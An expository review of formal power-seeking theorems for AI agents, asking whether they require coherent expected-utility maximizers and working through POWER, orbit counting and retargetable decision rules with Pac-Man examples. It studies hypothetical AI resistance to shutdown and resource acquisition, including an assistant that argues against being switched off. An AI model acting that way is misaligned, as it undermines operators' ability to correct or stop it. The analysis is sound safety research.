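# Do Formal Power-Seeking Results Require Coherent Expected-Utility Maximizers?

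## What power-seeking results claim and what a coherent agent is

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Over the past decade or so, several researchers studying the risks of advanced AI have tried to state this idea mathematically. They have proved a few power-seeking results, which are theorems stating that, under given conditions, agents with most objectives choose actions that keep more outcomes reachable. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known one in 2021. It is about optimal policies, which means it applies to agents that always choose the best available action.

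Real systems may not pursue a goal consistently. Suppose an operator tells an AI assistant that she will switch it off at noon, with its task half done, and the assistant accepts. She then rewords the message without changing its substance, and this time the assistant argues for finishing the task first. The two answers do not seem to come from a single stable goal, so it is unclear whether a theorem about agents that maximize a goal applies to the assistant.

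### The informal thesis

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is an early and widely read version of the idea. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have a number of "drives", which he defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post by Self-Aware Systems on Omohundro's website, illustrates the reasoning with a chess robot whose utility function counts only chess. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more chess, so any future in which that happens has very low utility. Maximizing expected utility therefore gives the robot the subgoal of preventing it, and the utility function includes no penalty for harming the person at the plug.

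*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016) reduces the argument to conditionals, such as that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more resources. This version drops expected utility and relies only on a goal and some means-end reasoning. The thesis has therefore circulated in two versions, one that relies on expected-utility maximization and one that seems to need much less. Omohundro's 2008 paper connects them by claiming that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of his argument posted on the forum LessWrong, treats this claim as a key assumption that no theorem directly implies.

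The name and the wording that later writers quote come from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources, but not power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that power plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's, and that later researchers brought it in. The term covers the other items, since survival, information and resources all leave an agent better able to get what it wants.

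Bostrom did not require agents to be perfectly consistent. He noted that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and he saw no general reason for an agent to remove every incoherence in its beliefs, since an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmaker loses little from them. But his thesis refers to "the agent's goal" in the singular, and the assistant in the example may not have one.

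### Useful for most goals, pursued by most agents

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's statement combines. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

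Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, draws the same distinction and emphasizes the downsides of seeking power. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources on the way. Gallow argues that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that the downsides would be small for a superintelligent agent has assumed something about its desires, which the thesis was supposed to leave open.

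Agents also differ in how far they pursue a goal. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad therefore separates Goal Pursuit from a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many agents would pursue such things far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. An argument for Goal Pursuit does not by itself establish the stronger claim.

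If inconsistency threatens the thesis anywhere, it does so at the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Whether money would help with a goal depends on the goal and the world, but whether an agent pursues money also depends on how it gets from goals to choices. The agent is usually assumed to do this by something like maximizing expected utility. Thorstad remarks that this may not be an obvious model of artificial agents, then sets the matter aside.

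### Expected utility and the four axioms

An outcome is a way for things to turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one; a certain outcome is a lottery with a single entry. A utility function u gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery L is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

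EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

An expected-utility maximizer assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and always picks an option with the highest average utility, where each outcome is weighted by its probability. Suppose an agent assigns 1 to coffee, 0.6 to tea and 0 to no drink. A café that serves only coffee, and whose machine works half the time, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A tea shop that can always serve tea has an expected utility of 0.6, so the agent goes there. If the coffee machine worked 70% of the time, the café's expected utility would be 0.7, and the agent would go to the café instead.

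Tarsney, who builds his own account of power on this model, calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". It concerns only instrumental rationality, so the agent can ultimately want anything. But it restricts the agent's choices considerably. In Tarsney's decision trees, the agent ranks its options in one fixed order, regardless of what other options are available or what it chose before.

The assumption that agents maximize expected utility gets much of its appeal from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries.

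- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A graduate torn between law and music, who finds neither career better and would not call them equally good either, violates it.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C. A shopper violates it if she takes the cheaper of two cameras whenever the difference in quality is slight, and so works her way down from the best to the worst, yet prefers the best to the worst when she sees them side by side.
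- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. A parent who would not accept any risk to a child's life for an extra dollar, however tiny the probability, violates it.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Many people would take $3,000 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but a 20 percent chance of $4,000 over a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75 percent chance of nothing mixed into both sides, so these people violate the axiom.

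Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are coherent.

The theorem proves less than people often take from it. An agent can count as an expected-utility maximizer without calculating any utilities, as long as its preferences fit the pattern. The proof also gives no reason to expect any particular agent, human or artificial, to satisfy the axioms. *AI prediction case study 5* credits the theorem with showing that others can exploit any agent who is not an expected-utility maximizer, but the theorem is not about exploitation. That claim comes from separate arguments, which add assumptions about the trades an agent will be offered and how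 it will respond. Tarsney is skeptical of one such argument, that optimization would weed out agents open to sure losses. Completeness, one of the axioms, is disputed even as a standard for rational people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require it, although most decision theorists think it should at least be possible to fill the gaps in a rational agent's preferences without breaking the other requirements.

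### Three kinds of inconsistent goal pursuit

The term "inconsistent goal pursuit" covers three departures from the model: noisy choice, objectives that change with context or time, and incomplete preferences.

A noisy chooser does not always pick the same thing when the options and conditions are the same. The tea drinker above would be noisy if she went to the tea shop on seven days in ten and to the unreliable café on the other three, though neither had changed. Her preferences may satisfy every axiom, but her choices do not always follow them. Coherent preferences alone therefore do not make an agent an expected-utility maximizer.

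An agent whose objective changes may perfectly fit some utility function at each moment, but not the same one throughout. The objective may change with context, as when a shopper buys minced beef labelled 75 percent lean but not the same beef labelled 25 percent fat. It may also change with time, as when someone resolves at midnight to get up at six, but at six would rather sleep. Instrumental rationality may allow change over time, even though an agent that wants something now seems to have a reason to keep wanting it. Bostrom himself allowed for exceptions, such as a person who decides to have a child while predicting that this will alter what they value. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

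A person who drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening need not have changed objectives, because coffee in the morning and coffee in the evening are different outcomes and one utility function can rank both. But with fine enough distinctions between outcomes, a utility function can fit any behavior. Even the assistant would count as coherent if we treated "shutdown after the first message" and "shutdown after the reworded message" as different outcomes. Calling an objective unstable therefore requires first deciding which differences between outcomes matter, and a difference in wording alone usually should not count.

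Incomplete preferences have gaps, which are pairs of options where the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, and the usual way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. If a graduate torn between law and music were exactly indifferent, an extra $500 a year on the lawyer's salary would make her prefer law. If she is just as torn with the extra money, she has a gap in her preferences between the two careers.

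All three can produce the same record of behavior. Suppose assistant A accepts shutdown with probability 0.7 however the operator words the message, and may be pursuing one fixed objective noisily. Assistant B always accepts when operators use one wording, which 70 percent of them do, and always refuses when they use another. B has no noise and no single objective. Both accept 70 percent of the time overall, but sending each assistant the same message ten times will almost always tell them apart. Assistant C has a preference gap between shutting down and carrying on, and happens to accept seven times in ten. Repeating the message cannot distinguish C from A. Making one option slightly better might, because if A slips more often when options are close in value, its acceptance rate will shift a little, while C's preferences give it no reason to change. Even that test is inconclusive, since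 some kinds of noise don't depend on value.

### Proof, truth and success

Debates about whether inconsistent agents seek power tend to conflate three questions. The easiest to settle is whether the proof of a given theorem needs a coherent agent, because one can read the proof and check whether it uses that assumption. If it does, the theorem doesn't cover the assistant, and many people would conclude that the assistant has no tendency to seek power.

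Even if the proof of a power-seeking result assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, the conclusion may also be true of other agents, though showing this takes a separate argument. Similarly, a proof that the angles of an equilateral triangle add up to 180 degrees might rely on the equal sides, but the conclusion is true of every triangle. Later theorems bear directly on whether power-seeking results extend to other agents, because they replace maximization with a weaker condition, roughly that changing the objective can redirect the agent's choice.

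Whether inconsistent agents would succeed in gaining power is a further question. If an agent gets each step of a twenty-step plan right nine times in ten, and a single mistake ruins the plan, it will succeed about one time in eight. Such an agent could favor power at every step and still rarely gain any. Its failures would be evidence that it is bad at carrying out long plans, but only weak evidence about what it was trying to do.

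## The theorem about optimal policies and what it assumes

Some power-seeking results are explicitly about maximizers. An early one appears in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which describes a universe divided into regions. At each time step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and adds these up. The paper defines the agent as one that carries out the feasible plan with the highest total utility.

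Extra resources never take an option away. Suppose an agent can gain resources without any lasting loss, in a region whose condition it doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. A plan that includes the panels does at least as well as the same plan without them, and does better if the agent has a use for the energy. So the agent has no reason to leave such resources alone unless its utility function gives it one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's reasoning obvious. The proof does not cover agents that don't pick the best plan, because they fall outside the paper's definition.

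*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) presents the theorem about optimal policies. The theorem compares the futures that different actions leave open and counts the objectives that favor each action, without a separate account of resources.

### Four arrangements out of six

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with Pac-Man. The player is at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the game can end only in these three ways, and the player assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the endings and always brings about the highest-valued one. There are six ways to assign the values.

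| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Survival is optimal for four of the six agents because they want a fruit and have to stay alive to get it. None of the six values survival for its own sake.

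With three endings, the table shows the answer directly, but a swapping argument gives it without listing the cases. In any arrangement where death is best, exchanging death's value with the cherry's gives the cherry the 10, so survival becomes optimal. Different arrangements stay different after the exchange, because repeating it restores the original. Survival is therefore optimal in at least as many arrangements as death. Exchanging death's value with the apple's instead produces a second set of arrangements that favor survival. The two sets don't overlap, so survival is optimal in at least twice as many arrangements as death.

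Swapping values also works in larger environments. Thorstad considers one with eight states, including a shutdown state and states in two rooms. He starts with an objective that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state at most 2, so shutting down is optimal. Swapping shutdown's value with that of a state in the right-hand room makes entering that room optimal, and a similar swap does the same for the left-hand room.

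### States, rewards and visits

Turner and colleagues state their theorems for a finite Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in one of finitely many states, knows which one, and chooses one of finitely many actions. The state and action determine the probability of each next state.

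A reward function R assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and its value from a state is the expected sum of the discounted rewards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. An agent with an optimal policy maximizes expected utility, where the outcomes are whole sequences of states and the utility of a sequence is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.

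Each policy has a visit distribution, which describes what the agent can do separately from what it wants. The distribution lists how often the agent can expect to be in each state, with later visits discounted just as rewards are. Suppose the right-hand path in Pac-Man first passes through a corridor, and that each ending lasts forever once reached. With γ at 0.9, going left gives one visit to the fork and then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to death. Going right for the cherry gives one visit to the fork, 0.9 to the corridor and 8.1 to the cherry. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its state.

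The set of visit distributions available from a state formally represents the agent's options there. It depends on the environment and the discount rate, but not on the reward function. The theorems can ignore options that are not strictly best under any reward function. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two states could also alternate between them forever, but alternating is never strictly better than staying in the state with the higher reward.

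### What POWER measures

The authors define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from it. They write their measure in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday notion:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy from state s, which is the most that an agent with reward function R can expect to get from there. E is an average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution, so POWER covers a range of goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The factor in front divides by the sum of the discount weights on all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). This sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and dividing by it puts the result on a fixed scale by turning a total into an average reward per future step.

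Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A dead player stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so death has a POWER of 1/2. A player in the corridor can choose the better of two fruits. The expected maximum of two such numbers is 2/3, so the corridor has a POWER of 2/3. With a third fruit, it would be 3/4. Since even death has a POWER of 1/2, a state's POWER means little except in comparison with another state's. An action counts as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER.

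For a patient agent, only steps that are hard to undo change POWER much. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount rate. When γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

An optimal agent sometimes takes the action that seeks less POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with three places to settle, and another leads more directly to two of those three. The first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because that is how often the best place is one of the two it reaches sooner. The claim that optimal agents tend to seek POWER is therefore not true by definition and needs conditions on the environment.

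POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains only one reward function, which gives 1 to death and 0 to everything else, death has the most POWER of any state. The paper needed a way to say that the corridor has more POWER than death without picking a distribution that guarantees it.

### Copies, orbits and "most"

The solution has two parts. The first is a way to compare sets of options. Set A contains a copy of set B if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option in B into an option in A. Suppose that Pac-Man can wait in the corridor indefinitely. Going left gives one visit to the fork and nine to death. Going right and waiting gives one visit to the fork and nine to the corridor. Swapping the names "death" and "corridor" turns the only option on the left into one of the options on the right, so the right contains a copy of the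 left.

If Pac-Man cannot wait, there is no copy, because no state on the right gets more than 8.1 visits. This can change what the agent does. Suppose the corridor has no reward and the agent is impatient, with γ at 0.4. The fruit comes one step later than death would, so a fruit worth 10 counts only as much as a death worth 4, and the agent goes left even when death is worth only 5. If we rearrange the values of the three endings as before, death is optimal in four of the six cases.

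For many pairs of options, neither set contains a copy of the other, so the theorem does not rank them. Tarsney proves a similar limit for his own account of power. Neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal ranks all the options an agent might face. Where options are unranked, the tendency to seek power does not help predict what the agent will do.

The other part is a way to count objectives. An orbit contains every version of an objective that results from permuting its values among the outcomes, so the six rows of the table form one orbit. Going right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favor right over left as favor left over right. This is a weaker sense of "most" than usual, since an even split satisfies it. There is also a proof that if the larger set has an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function, the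 reverse claim, that left is optimal for most reward functions, is false. The count gives every member of an orbit equal weight, but designers are more likely to give a system some objectives than others, so the count is not a probability that a given system will seek power.

Suppose rewards are discounted, the options after going right contain a copy of the options after going left, and the agent can reach the states on either side only by taking the corresponding action at the fork. Then, under these definitions, going right is optimal for most reward functions at any discount rate. If the agent also cannot return to the fork after going left, going right seeks more POWER for most distributions of reward functions.

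### Average reward and shutdown

Few environments have such exact symmetry, so another theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. A finite delay doesn't affect this average, so all that matters is where the agent settles. If one set of places to settle contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining places, then for most reward functions the agent does at least as well by settling somewhere in the larger set. Under this theorem, Pac-Man tends to survive whether or not he can wait in the corridor. The six-row table is also a case of this theorem.

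The theorem applies more easily because many environments are repetitive. For example, a robot that moves among three similar rooms has three similar sets of places to settle. Irregular randomness can still break this symmetry.

The claim that optimal agents resist shutdown comes from a corollary. There are usually many states in which an agent could stay forever, so for any one of them, most reward functions favor settling somewhere else. An agent might still pass through such a state, as when a robot pauses in the middle of a room. But an agent that shuts down cannot leave that state, so to settle elsewhere, it must avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

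### Where the agent enters the proof

The general proof is the swapping argument from the Pac-Man example, applied to sets of options. Suppose that under some reward function R, the best option on the left is strictly better than the best option on the right. Let R′ be the reward function that results from exchanging the rewards of the paired states, using the pairs that turn left-hand options into right-hand ones. Then:

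best left under R′ ≤ best right under R < best left under R ≤ best right under R′

The first inequality holds because each left-hand option scores the same under R′ as its copy on the right scores under R, and the best right-hand option scores at least as high as that copy. The strict inequality is the starting assumption. The last inequality holds because the best left-hand option has a copy on the right, which scores the same under R′ as the original does under R. So R′ favors right, and each reward function that favors left has its own partner that favors right, as in the table.

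The proof relies on a fixed reward function, R, which scores both sides of the fork and every later step. "Best right" means the best plan from the corridor onward, judged by the objective the agent has at the fork. If Pac-Man goes right for the cherry and stops wanting it on the way, the number for the right-hand side no longer describes what going right will bring. The reward function in the theorem is also the objective the agent maximizes, which need not be the reward that trained it. Turner and Tadepalli caution that a system trained on a reward will not necessarily maximize it in new situations.

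The proof assumes exact optimality in two places. First, it values each side by the best plan there, which assumes that the agent will find that plan and carry it out. Second, it infers that the agent goes right because right is better, which requires the agent to pick the better side however small the difference. The proof can tolerate some error. In the table, the best ending always beats the runner-up by 5, so an agent that never accepts an ending 5 or more below the best makes the same choices. But in larger environments, the gap between the best plan and the next best may be tiny.

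An agent's limits also affect which states give it power. You could choose the winning numbers in a lottery, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary environment in which the agent has an astronomical number of actions. From one state, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. From a second state, two of the actions each lead to a different ending, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent has more POWER in the second state, where it can choose among three endings. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find two of those endings, so it can do more from the first state. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER based on the policies an agent can find in practice, but their main theorems use the original version.

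"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states that its results apply only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Learned policies are rarely optimal, and most real tasks are only partly observable. Turner et al. expect the main conclusions to generalize, but they say the paper does not prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

The proof also requires reward to depend only on the state. An exchange moves values between states, and a state has the same value however the agent reached it. So the player cannot prefer dying while pressing one button to dying while pressing another, unless the two count as different states. Whether the tendency exists depends on this assumption.

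### Coherent agents with no tendency

The theorem is about reward functions, but Turner has since extended the reasoning to preferences. Relabelling the outcomes in an agent's coherent preferences also relabels them in the matching utility function, whose zero point and unit don't affect which option is best. The orbit of the preferences therefore matches the orbit of the utility function one to one, and the same share of each favors keeping options open. For example, if a player prefers death to the cherry and the cherry to the apple, relabelling the outcomes gives five other orderings, and a fruit comes first in four of the six.

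Whether coherence is evidence of power-seeking depends on which outcomes the preferences are about. If you knew only that a player had coherent preferences over the three endings, and you thought each of the six arrangements equally likely, you should give survival a probability of two-thirds. But the axioms apply to preferences over any set of outcomes, and a different set could give a different probability.

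In a longer version of the game, the player presses left or right eleven times. If the first press is left, the ghost kills Pac-Man and the screen stays black, although the player can keep pressing. If it is right, each later press produces a visibly different move, and the last one determines whether the game ends with the cherry or the apple. The player's utility function might depend on how the game ends, on everything that appears on the screen (an observation history), or on everything on the screen together with every button press (an action-observation history). For each of these three cases, the table counts the outcomes that follow death and survival. The last column gives the share of an orbit in which survival is optimal, if no two outcomes have the same value.

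| What the utility function is about | Outcomes after death | Outcomes after survival | Share favoring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The observation history | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The action-observation history | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

In the last row the tendency disappears. The player can press the buttons in 1,024 ways after dying, and if the presses are part of the outcome, death leads to as many outcomes as survival does. Each record that begins with death can then be paired with the record that begins with survival and has the same later presses. Swapping the values within every pair turns each arrangement that favors death into one that favors survival, and vice versa, so the two groups are the same size. With only three endings, swapping values does not always turn an arrangement that favors survival into one that favors death. If death is worth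 0, the cherry 10 and the apple 5, swapping the values of death and the apple leaves the cherry with the highest value, so the player still goes right.

An agent with a utility function of this kind might value dying and then pressing left ten times far above dying and then pressing right ten times. This preference is strange, but it violates none of the axioms. When outcomes are distinguished this finely, any way of playing is optimal for some utility function. For any rule for pressing the buttons, however erratic, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to every record in which all the presses follow the rule and 0 to every other record. Following the rule then gives an expected utility of 1, which is the maximum possible. The optimal policy for a randomly drawn utility function of this kind would look like random twitching. If we know only that an agent is coherent over such records,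 we can't predict anything about what it will do, including whether it will seek power.

Coherence does not tell us what agents are likely to want, so it cannot exclude an agent that cares which buttons it presses after the game is over, even if nobody would build one. Some objectives about actions are also quite ordinary. A person who keeps her promises cares about what she does as well as how things turn out. The claim that the tendency disappears applies to utility functions over full records in general. A particular one may still strongly favor survival, such as one that ignores the presses and values only fruit. The even split also depends on the game having no element of chance. If chance affects what happens, the count depends on the details.

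The tendency returns when the utility function depends only on what the screen shows. After death the screen stays black whatever buttons the player presses, so death leads to one observation history, while survival leads to 1,024. The tendency is much stronger here than for endings, because a surviving player can choose among many observation histories but only two fruits. A Markov decision process with average reward is like the first row, since it attaches reward to states and ignores the route to them. It therefore builds in some of the structure that produces the tendency, and this structure is separate from the requirement that the agent be coherent.

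Changes to the environment can have the same effect as changes to the objective. Suppose the game displayed each press on the screen after death. Death would then lead to 1,024 observation histories too, and an agent that cared only about the screen would have no tendency to survive. Or suppose that in the original game, a player who goes left can choose among three permanent game-over screens and values each separately. Three of the five endings would then be on the left, so death would be optimal in three-fifths of the arrangements.

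All of these agents have coherent preferences and maximize without error. Whether they tend to survive depends on what their utility functions are defined over and on how many distinct outcomes of that kind they can reach on each side of the fork.

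## Decision rules that do not maximize but can be redirected

A coherent agent may have no tendency to survive, like the player whose utility function covers every button press. An agent can also have this tendency without picking its best option. Suppose Pac-Man is back at the fork, with the same three endings worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, but now always brings about the one he values least. Death has the lowest value in two of the six arrangements, so he dies in two and survives in four, the same as the player who always brings about the best ending.

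This player is still a maximizer in a sense, because minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative. But Turner and Tadepalli treat the matching counts as a clue that the theorem about optimal policies does not depend on optimality. In their 2022 NeurIPS paper, they replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. The swapping argument works whenever exchanging the values of two endings redirects the agent from one to the other. A decision rule or training process is retargetable if permuting its objective can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

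### Redirecting a choice

A decision rule turns a setting, θ (theta), into a choice. The setting can be a utility function or anything else that permutations can rearrange. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when the setting is θ. In the Pac-Man example, let A contain only death, and let B contain the cherry and the apple. A setting favors A if p(A | θ) is larger than p(B | θ), favors B if it is smaller, and is a tie if the two are equal.

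A rule is "simply retargetable" from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B. For the player who picks the best ending, swapping the values of death and the cherry does this. By the same pairing as before, at least as many settings in every orbit favor B as favor A.

Turner and Tadepalli get a stronger result from rules that several permutations can redirect. A rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

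- Redirection: each permutation turns every setting in the orbit that favors A into one that favors B.
- Permission: the new settings are among those the rule can receive.
- No overlap: two different permutations never lead to the same setting, even from different starting points.

Their main theorem is that if a rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, at least n times as many members of every orbit favor B as favor A. The proof only requires counting. Let a be the number of settings in an orbit that favor A, and b the number that favor B. A permutation never sends two different settings to the same place, so the first permutation turns the a settings into a different settings that favor B. Each of the other permutations does the same, and none of the results overlap. So at least n × a settings favor B:

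b ≥ n × a

So A is favored in at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit, and B is at least as likely as A in the rest, which is at least n/(n + 1). For Pac-Man, n is 2, so B's share is at least two-thirds. If 500 fruits lay on the right, and swapping death's value with any fruit's value redirected the player to that fruit, the share would be at least 500/501, or 99.8 percent. The 2021 paper on optimal policies had only conjectured that a larger set of options brings a proportionally stronger tendency, and Turner and Tadepalli proved it.

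The share includes ties, so a rule that made death and survival equally likely in every arrangement would satisfy the theorem without tending toward survival.

The count can fail without the no-overlap condition, as an example adapted from Turner and Tadepalli's appendix shows. Suppose a player reads the three values in a circle, from death to the cherry to the apple and back to death. He goes left if they run 10, 5, 0 in that direction, and right if they run 10, 0, 5. Exchanging any two values reverses their order around the circle, so exchanging death's value with either fruit's always sends a left-going player right. Three arrangements send him left and three send him right, even though having two such exchanges looks like twofold retargetability. Applying both exchanges to the three left-going arrangements gives six results, but these are the three right-going arrangements, each counted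 twice.

The permission condition matters when designers would never use some objectives. If they gave the player only objectives that ranked death highest, every exchange would produce an objective outside the permitted set. The theorem would not apply, and a player who picked the best ending would always go left.

### The rule and the policy it produces

Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the policy it produces. A policy that goes right at the fork may be just a list of which button to press in each state, with no values to swap. But someone can rerun the training with a different reward function and check whether the new policy goes left.

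They work through a small example of such a process. An agent has 100 tries at five levers, each of which pays its own fixed amount. On most tries it pulls the lever that looks best so far, but with a small probability, ε (epsilon), it tries another. After training, it always pulls the lever with the highest estimated payoff. The chance that the agent never tries the best lever is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 8 percent if ε is 0.1.

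Let A contain the first lever and B the other four. Training favors the first lever only if it pays the most, and swapping its payoff with another lever's makes the trained agent very likely to pull the other lever instead. The training process is therefore fourfold retargetable. In at least four-fifths of every orbit of payoffs, the trained agent is at least as likely to pull one of the other four levers as the first. This holds even though training sometimes produces an agent that pulls a lever that doesn't pay the most.

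The theorem does not require the finished policy to be consistent. Its probabilities include randomness from training, the policy's behavior and the environment, so the theorem still applies to an erratic policy if changing the reward shifts those probabilities enough. The policy also does not need to value the reward used to train it. But applying the theorem to a given training process requires showing that the process responds to changes in its reward in the required way. Turner and Tadepalli call it speculation that different reward functions would instill different goals in advanced systems.

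The theorem compares two sets of outcomes, and its statement does not involve power. Power is relevant only through the choice of sets, as when Pac-Man can reach the larger set only by staying alive.

### Seven rules at the same fork

Turner and Tadepalli prove that seven decision rules have this tendency. One is satisficing, or accepting any option that is good enough, which Herbert Simon discussed in 1956. Another is quantilizing, or picking at random from the top fraction of options, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizing.

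The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives when each rule is applied to the three endings. Each column covers two of the six arrangements, because swapping the two fruits' values does not affect his chance of survival.

| Rule | How the player picks an ending | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Picks the best | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random among optimal | Picks at random from those tied for best | 0 | 1 | 1 |
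| Utility-minimizing | Picks the worst | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann | Picks each with a probability proportional to e raised to its value | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Best of two | Draws twice at random and keeps the better | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Satisficing | Picks at random from those worth at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Quantilizing | Picks at random from the top half | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Turner and Tadepalli tabulate the optimal, utility-minimizing, Boltzmann and satisficing rules. The other three rows follow from their definitions. For the Boltzmann rule, they divide each value by a temperature before taking the exponential, and the table uses a temperature of 1. Best of two is a case of their best-of-k rule, in which the agent draws k options at random with replacement and keeps the best. The quantilizer picks at random from the top half of the three endings. That half consists of the best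 ending and half of the second-best, so it picks the best with probability 2/3 and the second-best with probability 1/3.

Six of the seven rules favor survival in four of the six arrangements and death in two. The seventh, the satisficer, strictly favors survival in two and ties in four. When death is worth 10 or 5, death and one of the fruits both pass the threshold of 3, so the player picks each half of the time. He is more likely to survive than to die only when death is worth 0. Turner and Tadepalli claim in their table's caption that two-thirds of the arrangements strictly favor survival under each of their four rules, but their own figures for the satisficer contradict this. The theorem still holds because it requires at least twice as many arrangements to favor survival as favor death, and none favor death.

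This count depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is above 5 but no higher than 10, only the best ending passes, and the satisficer behaves like the optimal player. If it is 0 or lower, all three endings pass and he picks one at random. Two of the three are fruits, so he survives with probability 2/3 in all six arrangements. The least demanding satisficer therefore strictly favors survival in more arrangements than the optimal player does.

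### Why symmetry is enough

The survival probability in every row of the table averages exactly 2/3 over the six arrangements because all seven rules are symmetric. Symmetry means that relabelling the outcomes in the objective relabels the choice in the same way. If death and the cherry swap values, the player's probabilities of choosing them also swap.

A symmetric rule over these three endings assigns one probability to the highest-valued ending, another to the middle one and another to the lowest, and these add up to one. Death has each value in one-third of the arrangements, so its average probability is one-third. The average would be the same for a player who always picked his second-best ending, because it depends only on how many endings there are on each side.

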